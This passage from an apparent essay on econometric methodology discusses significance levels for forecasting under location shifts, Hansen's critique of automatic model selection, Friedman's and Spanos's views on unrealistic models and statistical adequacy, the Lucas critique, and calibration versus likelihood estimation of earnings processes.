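The earlier forecasting rule was to include a regressor if its population t-value $\tau$ is above 1, which leads to a test at the 16% level. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) asked whether the rule still holds when the regressor itself undergoes a location shift.

Suppose the regressor jumps by $\delta$ and the forecaster knows its new value. If she left it out of the model, the jump adds $\beta^2\delta^2$ to her squared error, where $\beta$ is its true coefficient. If she included it, the jump multiplies the error in her estimate of $\beta$, adding $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)\,\delta^2$. The jump increases her error either way, but the two increases are equal when $\beta$ is one standard error from zero, so the break-even point is still $\tau=1$.

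The table gives their results for 50 observations and a shift of four standard deviations. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by that of a model that always includes the regressor.

| Situation and rule | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift: always leave out | 0.981 | 1.001 | 1.060 | 1.295 |
| No shift: 16% test | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.016 | 1.001 |
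| Shift, new value known: always leave out | 0.709 | 1.014 | 1.927 | 5.582 |
| Shift, new value known: 16% test | 0.756 | 1.009 | 1.256 | 1.022 |
| Shift last period, no-change forecast of regressors: always leave out | 0.871 | 0.990 | 1.273 | 2.078 |
| Shift last period, no-change forecast of regressors: 16% test | 0.892 | 0.993 | 1.075 | 1.005 |

If the shift comes in the period the forecaster is predicting and she expects the regressors to be at their old means, every ratio is 1.000 because she misses the shift whichever model she uses.

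Castle and colleagues then ran simulations with 15 candidate regressors and 100 observations, using Autometrics at significance levels from 0.1% to 50%. In the case below, eight regressors matter, with $\tau$ between 0.5 and 4, and their means shift. The adaptive device starts from each regressor's last value and adjusts for its latest change. The last row is for an average of forecasts from several methods.

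| Forecast of the regressors | Significance level | No shift | Period of the shift | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past averages | 5% | 1.63 | 17.58 | 40.40 |
| Past averages | 16% | 1.64 | 17.54 | 41.28 |
| Adaptive device | 5% | 2.26 | 18.77 | 3.91 |
| Adaptive device | 16% | 2.30 | 18.96 | 3.46 |
| Average of several methods | 16% | 1.52 | 17.79 | 16.54 |

Changing the forecasting device after the shift cuts the squared error by more than 90%, whereas the significance level makes little difference. A forecaster who knew the true equation but expected the regressors to equal their past averages would have had an error of 39.50 in the last column. Using the true equation without knowing the future regressors was the best option in only 4 of 14 cases.

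The best significance level also depended on how strong the regressors' effects were. When every relevant regressor had a $\tau$ of 4, a 5% test did best, because it kept nearly all of them and let in fewer irrelevant ones. With weaker effects, 16% was often better. Castle and colleagues suggest a level between 10% and 16% for a forecaster who doesn't know which situation she is in, and consider the choice much less important than dealing with shifts.

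Loose selection is risky when irrelevant regressors might shift. The published version, *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (2021), reports that when only irrelevant regressors shift, including any of them harms the forecast, because their small, mistaken coefficients multiply a large jump. An autoregression that ignores all the regressors is then almost always better. When only relevant regressors shift, loose selection is preferable, provided the forecaster can observe the shift. An economist who has a hundred candidates and doubts most of them therefore has reason to use a stricter significance level, because a 16% test would keep about 16 irrelevant regressors, any of which might jump.

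### Does the method need a true model?

PcGets was the subject of *A Dialogue Concerning a New Instrument for Econometric Modeling* (Granger and Hendry, 2005). Bruce Hansen objected that the method relies on assumptions economists should abandon. As the dialogue describes it, the method assumes that the data come from a linear equation with a finite number of regressors, all among the candidates, and with normal errors of constant variance. The choice of tests and their critical values depend on the errors being normal.

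Hansen also objected to the goal of PcGets. Its many checks all test how well a model fits the data, but he wanted economists to judge a model by how well it serves its purpose. His impulse-response simulations had shown that different purposes can call for very different models, and a search for a single well-fitting model can't find all of them.

Castle and Hendry's later paper contains a reply to the first objection. They call it "essentially impossible" to specify a model that contains the whole data-generating process (DGP), and they consider the most realistic starting model to be one that omits some relevant variables and includes some irrelevant ones. They report that selection from such a model can give estimates closer to the DGP's coefficients than fitting a theory that also leaves variables out.

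For example, let $y=x+w+e$, where the economist has no data on $w$. Apart from a jump of 2 in both $x$ and $w$ halfway through the sample, they are independent and have variance 1. If she regresses $y$ on $x$ alone, the jumps raise the coefficient from 1 to about 1.5. If the search finds a step indicator for the right date, the coefficient returns to about 1, although she still doesn't know what $w$ is. The indicator wouldn't help if $x$ and $w$ also moved together between jumps, and she can't use it to predict the next jump in $w$.

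Indicators also weaken the objection about normal errors. Castle and Hendry describe simulations in which the errors had much fatter tails than a normal distribution. The search kept many impulse indicators for the extreme observations, and the remaining errors were close enough to normal that the tests kept irrelevant variables only slightly more often than they should.

Selection itself distorts the estimates, another of Hansen's complaints. If a coefficient's true value is two standard errors from zero, a 1% test keeps it about 28% of the time, and the estimates it keeps average about 3.2 standard errors. Castle and Hendry use the test's known cut-off to correct for this. Their correction considerably shrinks the coefficients on irrelevant variables kept by mistake, but somewhat raises the average squared error of the estimates for relevant ones.

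The reply shows that the method can be useful when the starting model is false. It doesn't show that the method is the best choice then, because it compares the method with a theory that nobody tried to extend, and not with AIC, model averaging or a criterion tied to the economist's purpose. Work from Hendry's side gives some support to Hansen's point about purpose. Castle and Hendry use significance levels of 1% or less to find which variables belong in an equation, while the forecasting simulations support levels of 10% to 16%, so the same program should choose different models for the two tasks.

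In *Comments on the 20th Anniversary Issue of Econometric Theory* (2005), Granger preferred to have several good methods available, including PcGets, and to compare and possibly combine their results. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, an average of three forecasts ranked first across all the experiments at the 10% level, although a fast-adapting forecasting device was far better just after a shift.

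## Is approximation enough? Adequacy, explanation and policy

Hansen wants economists to judge a model by how well it serves its purpose, while Hendry also wants it to describe the past well. Economists have argued about this at least since 1953, when Milton Friedman published "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Many still use his arguments to defend false models, and critics complain that economists could use them to excuse almost any model.

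### Friedman's defence

Friedman thought it was a mistake to reject a theory because its assumptions are unrealistic. Every theory leaves a great deal out, so its assumptions are always unrealistic to some extent. He wanted economists to judge a theory by how well it predicts what it was designed to explain. In one of his examples, the leaves on a tree grow as if each had worked out where it would get the most sunlight. Leaves can't work anything out, but someone who assumes this will correctly predict that the foliage is denser on the sunny side. Likewise, an economist may assume that firms calculate the most profitable price, even if managers say they don't.

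Readers disagree about what Friedman meant. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls the essay a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients that can be combined into several different positions. Whether a model meets Friedman's standard depends partly on what counts as a prediction. If forecasting next year's figures is enough, the model of the training programme passes, because it correctly forecasts the wages of next year's trainees. But Friedman also said economics should predict the consequences of changes in circumstances. The model fails that test because it is wrong about what would happen if the government made the training compulsory.

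ECAEF's *“All models are wrong” is not a good excuse*, a blog post that a foundation for Austrian economics republished, distinguishes assumptions that simplify a problem from assumptions that change it. A world map leaves out nearly everything but still shows where the continents are. A map of invented continents is wrong in a different way, even if a ship's captain happens to reach port with it. The blogger was responding to a study in which dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models sometimes forecast better when the researchers mislabelled the data, for instance by swapping consumption and output. If so, the models' forecasting success can't come from the theory's account of how consumption differs from output.

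It isn't always obvious whether an economist's assumption only simplifies the problem or changes it. Treating all households as identical only simplifies Hall's theory of consumption if utility is quadratic, because total consumption then behaves as one household's would. With most other utility functions, the same assumption changes the problem.

### What statistical adequacy requires

In *Statistical Adequacy and the Trustworthiness of Empirical Evidence*, Spanos (2010) argues that defenders of unrealistic models confuse two kinds of error. A model is substantively inadequate if it fails to explain the phenomenon, perhaps because it omits an important cause. It is statistically inadequate if its probabilistic assumptions don't hold for the data. Any idealized theory is substantively unrealistic to some degree, and Spanos complains that economists use this as an "alibi" for not checking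 the statistical assumptions. He estimates that fewer than 1% of empirical studies in economics rest on validated statistical assumptions.

The usual linear regression has five assumptions to check. Given the regressors, the outcome must have a normal distribution, a mean that is a linear function of the regressors, and a variance that doesn't depend on them. The observations must be independent, and the coefficients and variance must stay the same throughout the sample. These assumptions don't require the economist to list every cause of the outcome or explain how the causes work. In *Statistical Model Validation*, Spanos (2023) also requires them to be only approximately valid. Adequacy is therefore a weaker requirement than literal truth and resembles Hendry's idea of congruence.

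Spanos wants adequacy mainly because significance tests and confidence intervals can be badly wrong without it. He describes a simulation from his work with Anya McGuirk in which the true slope was 0.5 and the nominal significance level was 5%. The fitted equation was correct in one version, and in the other it left out a time trend that was in the true equation.

| | 50 observations | 100 observations |
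|---|---|---|
| Correct equation: average estimated slope | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct equation: test rejects the true slope | 5% | 5% |
| Trend left out: average estimated slope | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Trend left out: test rejects the true slope | 100% | 100% |
| Trend left out: test rejects the true intercept | 77% | 97% |
| Trend left out: $R^2$ | 0.98 | 0.995 |

The regressor was trending, so the fitted equation attributed the effect of the missing trend to it. More data made the tests worse. An economist who looked only at $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the equation accounts for, would have thought the equation excellent. The slope is useless as an estimate of the regressor's effect, but the equation might still forecast the outcome quite well as long as both variables kept trending in the same way.

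Simple tests can sometimes catch such problems. Spanos compares two samples of 100 observations with nearly identical averages, 3.21 and 3.28, and similar standard errors. He counts the runs in each sample, which are unbroken stretches of values on the same side of the middle. If the observations are independent, there should be about 51 runs. The first sample has 50, but the second has only 32. Neighbouring values in the second sample therefore tend to be alike, so its standard error can't be trusted.

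He uses the same reasoning against Friedman. If economists judge a theory by its predictions, they need statistical tools to assess those predictions, and the tools are unreliable if the statistical model is inadequate. This is a fair objection to relying on a model's own standard errors, but a much weaker one to comparing forecast errors on held-out data. The Diebold–Mariano test for such comparisons requires the difference in losses to behave regularly over time, but it doesn't require either model's assumptions to hold.

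### The case against AIC

Spanos makes two criticisms of AIC, BIC and similar criteria. The first is that they rank the candidate models without checking whether any of them is adequate. Each criterion is calculated from the likelihood, and if the candidates share a false assumption, all their likelihoods are wrong.

In an example from *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference*, Spanos (2010) regresses the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 on a series that he calls only a "special predictor". The fit seems superb, with an $R^2$ of 0.995 and a t-value of 79. Among polynomials in the predictor up to the fifth degree, AIC, BIC and Hannan–Quinn all select the fourth.

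However, tests of the straight-line regression reject independence, with a p-value of 0.015, and overwhelmingly reject the assumption that the coefficients stay constant. Changing the degree of the polynomial doesn't fix either problem. When Spanos adds a time trend and two lags of each variable, the model passes his tests. A joint test of the coefficients on the predictor and its lags then gives a p-value of 0.93, so the predictor apparently has nothing to do with the population.

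This example shows that a criterion can't reveal that a list of models is poor. But AIC would have solved the problem if the list had been better. By Spanos's figures, an autoregression with a trend and two lags of population has an AIC about 162 points lower than the fourth-degree polynomial's. The tests were useful because they showed that the list needed to be longer, and Granger and colleagues would also use them this way.

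The second charge is that choosing by AIC amounts to running tests without controlling their error rates. Take the choice between a straight line and a cubic with 35 observations. The cubic has two more coefficients, so AIC prefers it if

$$35\,\log\frac{\hat\sigma_1^2}{\hat\sigma_2^2}>4,$$

where $\hat\sigma_1^2$ and $\hat\sigma_2^2$ are the average squared residuals of the line and the cubic. This is the same as rejecting the straight line when the usual F-statistic exceeds 1.82. If the straight line is true, that happens 18% of the time. The corresponding rates are 4.7% for BIC and 11.4% for Hannan–Quinn.

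Spanos objects that these error rates depend on the sample size and the number of parameters, and that economists generally don't know them. But his own calculation shows that an economist can work them out for a pair of nested models. A forecaster also has no reason to prefer a 5% error rate, since the rule for including a useful regressor implies a looser test. The error rates are harder to work out for a long list of models, and they are wrong if the models' shared assumptions fail, but the error rates of ordinary tests are also wrong when their assumptions fail.

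Spanos then applies the criteria to a list that does contain an adequate model, one with a linear trend and two lags. BIC selects it, while AIC and Hannan–Quinn select a cubic trend. When he drops the irrelevant predictor from every candidate, BIC also switches to the cubic trend, and he concludes that its earlier success was luck.

The reported figures don't support much of this. The average squared residual is 0.0346 for the linear-trend model with the predictor and 0.0193 for the one without it. Adding variables can't worsen a least-squares fit, so if the data are the same, at least one figure must be wrong. In the second comparison, an F-test of the linear trend against the cubic gives a p-value of about 0.04, so an economist using an ordinary 5% test would have made the same choice as the criteria. That choice is a mistake only if Spanos's other tests have identified the right model,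 and nobody knows the true process for the US population.

He also rejects model averaging, arguing that averaging over misspecified models can never make inference reliable. This claim is too strong, since an equal mixture of the two false models in the recession example gave exactly the true distribution.

### How much the checks can establish

Economists use tests to decide whether a model is adequate, and a test can miss a fault. Spanos acknowledges this and considers a missed fault more serious than a false alarm, because an economist has another chance to correct a false alarm when she revises the model. He recommends using several tests that rely on different assumptions and check for different faults.

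That won't work for one of his own examples. Suppose an economist tests an average using 100 observations and assumes they are independent, when in fact every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The true variance of her average is 10.9 times what she would calculate from the correct variance of a single observation, and a one-sided 5% test will reject a true hypothesis 31.7% of the time. With 1,000 observations, it will do so about 44% of the time.

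If the data are normal, no test on this one sample could detect an equal correlation between every pair of observations. Such a correlation has the same effect as adding one random amount to all the observations. This might happen if she surveyed 100 firms in a single year and the same oil price affected them all. The shared amount moves the average but leaves the differences between firms exactly as independence would imply. She would need data from other years to detect it.

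Whether a test detects a fault in a model can depend on the sample size. Suppose a model treats observations as independent, but each has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous one, and the correlation dies away as in an AR(1). A two-sided 5% test of the average that relies on this model will reject a true value about 7.6% of the time, whether the sample is 100 or 1,000. But a 5% test for the correlation will detect it in only about 17% of samples of 100, compared with about 88% of samples of 1,000. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, yet it will usually pass in the smaller sample and fail in the larger one. Calling a model "approximately valid" therefore requires a tolerance, such as how far the actual error rate may be from 5%. Haavelmo demanded this of people who called a theory almost true.

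A model can also fail the tests and still be the best one for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 observations and leaves out twenty mutually uncorrelated variables, each with a population t-value of 0.9. Omitting them adds 1.6% of the error variance to her squared error, while estimating their coefficients would add 2%, so she forecasts better without them. But a 5% test that all twenty coefficients are zero would reject her model about 65% of the time.

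The no-change forecast, which did best after a jump in the mean, would do even worse in such tests. If the series varies independently around its mean, consecutive errors from that forecast have a correlation of −0.5, which a test on 100 quarters of data would almost certainly detect. Spanos counts prediction among the uses that require an adequate model. He is right about the margin of error a model puts around its forecast, but a forecaster can still get a good forecast from an inadequate model and estimate the margin of error from the model's past errors.

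Some critics also object to using the same data to check a model and then to draw conclusions from it. Spanos replies that the two tasks can use different information from the data. In a simple normal model, the checks can depend only on the standardised residuals, which are independent of the sample average and variance. So if the model is correct, checking it doesn't distort a later test of the average. This is a good answer when a model passes at the first attempt. But if an economist revises her model several times until it passes, the data have influenced her choice, and the residuals' independence in the original model doesn't remove that influence.

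### Why a good forecast can mislead a government

As the training example showed, a model can forecast well, pass every statistical test and still be badly wrong about the effect of a policy. Statistical adequacy can't rule out this error. Spanos says that reliable causal knowledge also requires economists to look for omitted causes and false causal claims. During the debate over government spending after the 2008 financial crisis, he knew of no model that had passed both kinds of check.

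In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why equations that forecast well can fail when policy changes. People's behaviour depends on their expectations, which depend partly on the government's policy. If the policy changes, people will behave differently, and an equation estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

Consumption was one of his examples. Suppose a household can save and borrow at an interest rate $r$, and always plans to spend the same amount each year. Its income turns out to be one pound higher than expected, and a fraction $\rho$ of any such surprise carries over from each year to the next. The household can then afford to raise its yearly spending by

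$$\frac{r}{1+r-\rho}$$

pounds. At an interest rate of 2%, it will spend an extra 2 pence a year if the surprise is a one-off bonus, 17 pence if $\rho=0.9$, and the whole pound if the rise is permanent.

An economist whose data come from a period when $\rho$ was 0.9 will estimate 17 pence. Her equation will forecast well as long as $\rho$ stays at 0.9. If the government then makes an unexpected, permanent tax cut, households will spend six times as much of it as she predicts. If it sends out a one-off rebate, they will spend about an eighth as much as she predicts. Their preferences haven't changed in either case. In Haavelmo's terms, the 17 pence isn't autonomous, because it depends on $\rho$ as well as on households' preferences.

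Lucas wanted economists to model the things a new policy should leave unchanged, such as preferences and technology, and then work out how people would respond. This approach helps only if the model describes people's decisions well. A household that is short of money and can't borrow might spend the whole rebate, although the formula implies that it would spend 2 pence. An economist can therefore follow Lucas's advice and still predict a policy's effects worse than someone who looked at what happened after the last rebate.

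Syll is more pessimistic in *The main reason why almost all econometric models are wrong*. He thinks stable causal relations hardly exist in real economies, and that estimates from one time and place therefore have little value in another. He cites econometricians' poor record of prediction, but this is weak evidence for so broad a claim. An unexpected event can make a forecast fail even if the theory behind it is right, as in Hendry's rocket example.

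### Matching moments or fitting histories

Economists who follow Lucas still have to choose numbers for preferences and for the risks that households face. Many use calibration, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott popularized with a 1982 paper on business cycles. Economists who calibrate a model choose parameter values that make it reproduce a few summary statistics of the data, called moments, such as the variance of earnings. They then use the model to study saving or the effects of a policy.

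In *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, Cheng and Toda (2026) asked whether matching the chosen moments is enough to determine the economic answer. They used 28,422 annual earnings records for 4,683 American men aged 30 to 60, taken every second year from 1996 to 2022. After removing the differences in earnings that age, education and the year could predict, they modelled the rest as the sum of a permanent difference between men, a persistent part that fades slowly, and a transitory shock that affects only one year.

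They compared four processes for the persistent part. The simplest is an AR(1) with normal shocks. In the second, the shocks come from a mixture of two normal distributions, so very large ones are more common. The third adds occasional losses of earnings with lasting effects. In the fourth, Cheng and Toda's own, earnings become more volatile as the persistent part moves away from its average. In their long-run versions, all four can have exactly the same variance and the same correlations between years, so we can't use those moments to distinguish them.

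Nobody observes the persistent part directly, so the likelihood is hard to calculate. Cheng and Toda replace its continuous range with a grid of several hundred values and give each a starting probability. For each man, they multiply each probability by the density that the grid value implies for his first recorded earnings. These products sum to the density of that record. They then rescale the products to sum to one, which gives updated probabilities, and apply the model's transition probabilities to get the probabilities for his next record. Multiplying the densities of all his records gives the likelihood of his complete history, which they average over possible values of his permanent difference.

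The assumed distribution of the transitory shock mattered a great deal. When Cheng and Toda allowed it to follow a mixture of two normal distributions, the log-likelihood of each of the four models rose by more than 1,500 points, and the estimated persistence in the simplest model rose from 0.923 to 0.979. Under the formula for household spending, the increase in persistence alone raises the spending response to a persistent one-pound surprise from 21 pence to 49 pence.

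They also calibrated each model to 70 moments, including the spread and skewness of earnings changes, the frequency of very large changes and the variance of earnings at different ages. They fixed the moments and their weights before calculating any results. They then put each version into the same model of saving, in which households build up assets to protect themselves against bad years and can't borrow. The table gives average assets, in years of average earnings, for the versions with mixed transitory shocks. The last column covers calibrations that match the moments almost as well as the reported one.

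| Persistent part of earnings | Log-likelihood, estimated by likelihood | Assets, estimated by likelihood | Assets, calibrated | Assets, near-equivalent calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | −13,694 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Mixed shocks | −12,850 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 to 8.2 |
| Losses with scars | −13,038 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 to 7.2 |
| Changing volatility | −12,765 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 to 9.3 |

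In the table, all four calibrated models fitted the complete histories worse than every model Cheng and Toda estimated by maximum likelihood. This is partly inevitable, because maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that fit the histories best, so a model can't fit them better when calibrated. It is more surprising that the richer calibrated models fitted worse than the simplest model estimated by likelihood. The calibrated model with scarring losses, for example, had a log-likelihood of −13,877.

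In the same comparison, however, the simplest calibrated model matched the 70 moments better than any model estimated by likelihood. Its weighted squared discrepancy was 0.041, and the lowest among the likelihood estimates was 0.114. Each method does well by its own standard, so neither result shows which standard an economist should use.

The range of near-equivalent calibrations is stronger evidence against relying on the moments. Cheng and Toda counted a calibration as near-equivalent if its discrepancy exceeded the reported one by less than the discrepancy that would result from missing every target by one standard error. For the changing-volatility model, such calibrations imply average assets of 3.1 to 9.3 years of earnings. These ranges include only the calibrations that Cheng and Toda evaluated, so the full ranges could be wider. The choice of targets also affects implied wealth.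 In an earlier calibration to 18 moments of earnings changes, the models with mixed shocks and scarring losses implied more than twice as much wealth as their likelihood estimates, but with 70 moments they implied less.

Cheng and Toda advise economists to select a model by its likelihood and then use moments to find out where it fails. They do this themselves with two-year changes in earnings. Extreme changes are far more common in the data than under a normal distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 10.8 (a normal distribution has zero). The models in the table produce values between 5.1 and 7.7 when estimated by likelihood.

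Spanos would presumably object to ranking models that fail such an obvious check. Cheng and Toda can reply that, by White's and Vuong's results, the likelihood still measures which false model is closer to the data-generating process, and that their standard errors allow for misspecification. That justifies the ranking, but the model closest to the earnings histories isn't necessarily the best one for studying saving. The changing-volatility model has the highest likelihood, yet it produces too many very low earnings among men over 40, a risk that people save against. Likelihood also leaves open much of the question of how much people save, because Vuong's test doesn't clearly separate this model from the mixed-shock model, and the two imply average assets of 10.5 and 7.4 years of earnings.

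Kydland and Prescott defended calibration in 1996 by comparing a model to a thermometer. Its maker marks the levels that the mercury reaches in freezing and boiling water, then uses it to measure temperatures she doesn't know. They wanted an economist to check that her model gives roughly the right answers to questions she can already answer before using it on one she can't. On this view, it may not matter if a model fits complete earnings histories badly, because some features of those histories, such as any errors men make in reporting their earnings, have nothing to do with saving. Cheng and Toda acknowledge that part of the transitory shock is probably reporting error, but they treat all of it as real risk in their saving model.

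This is a reasonable defence of choosing moments to suit the question, but it holds only if the chosen moments determine the answer. Two marks are enough for a thermometer because mercury expands almost evenly between them. In the changing-volatility model, 70 moments still left average assets uncertain by a factor of three. An economist could narrow the range by adding a target closer to the question, such as households' actual wealth. Average wealth would then no longer be a prediction of the model, but she could still use the model to estimate how saving would respond to a larger income transfer.
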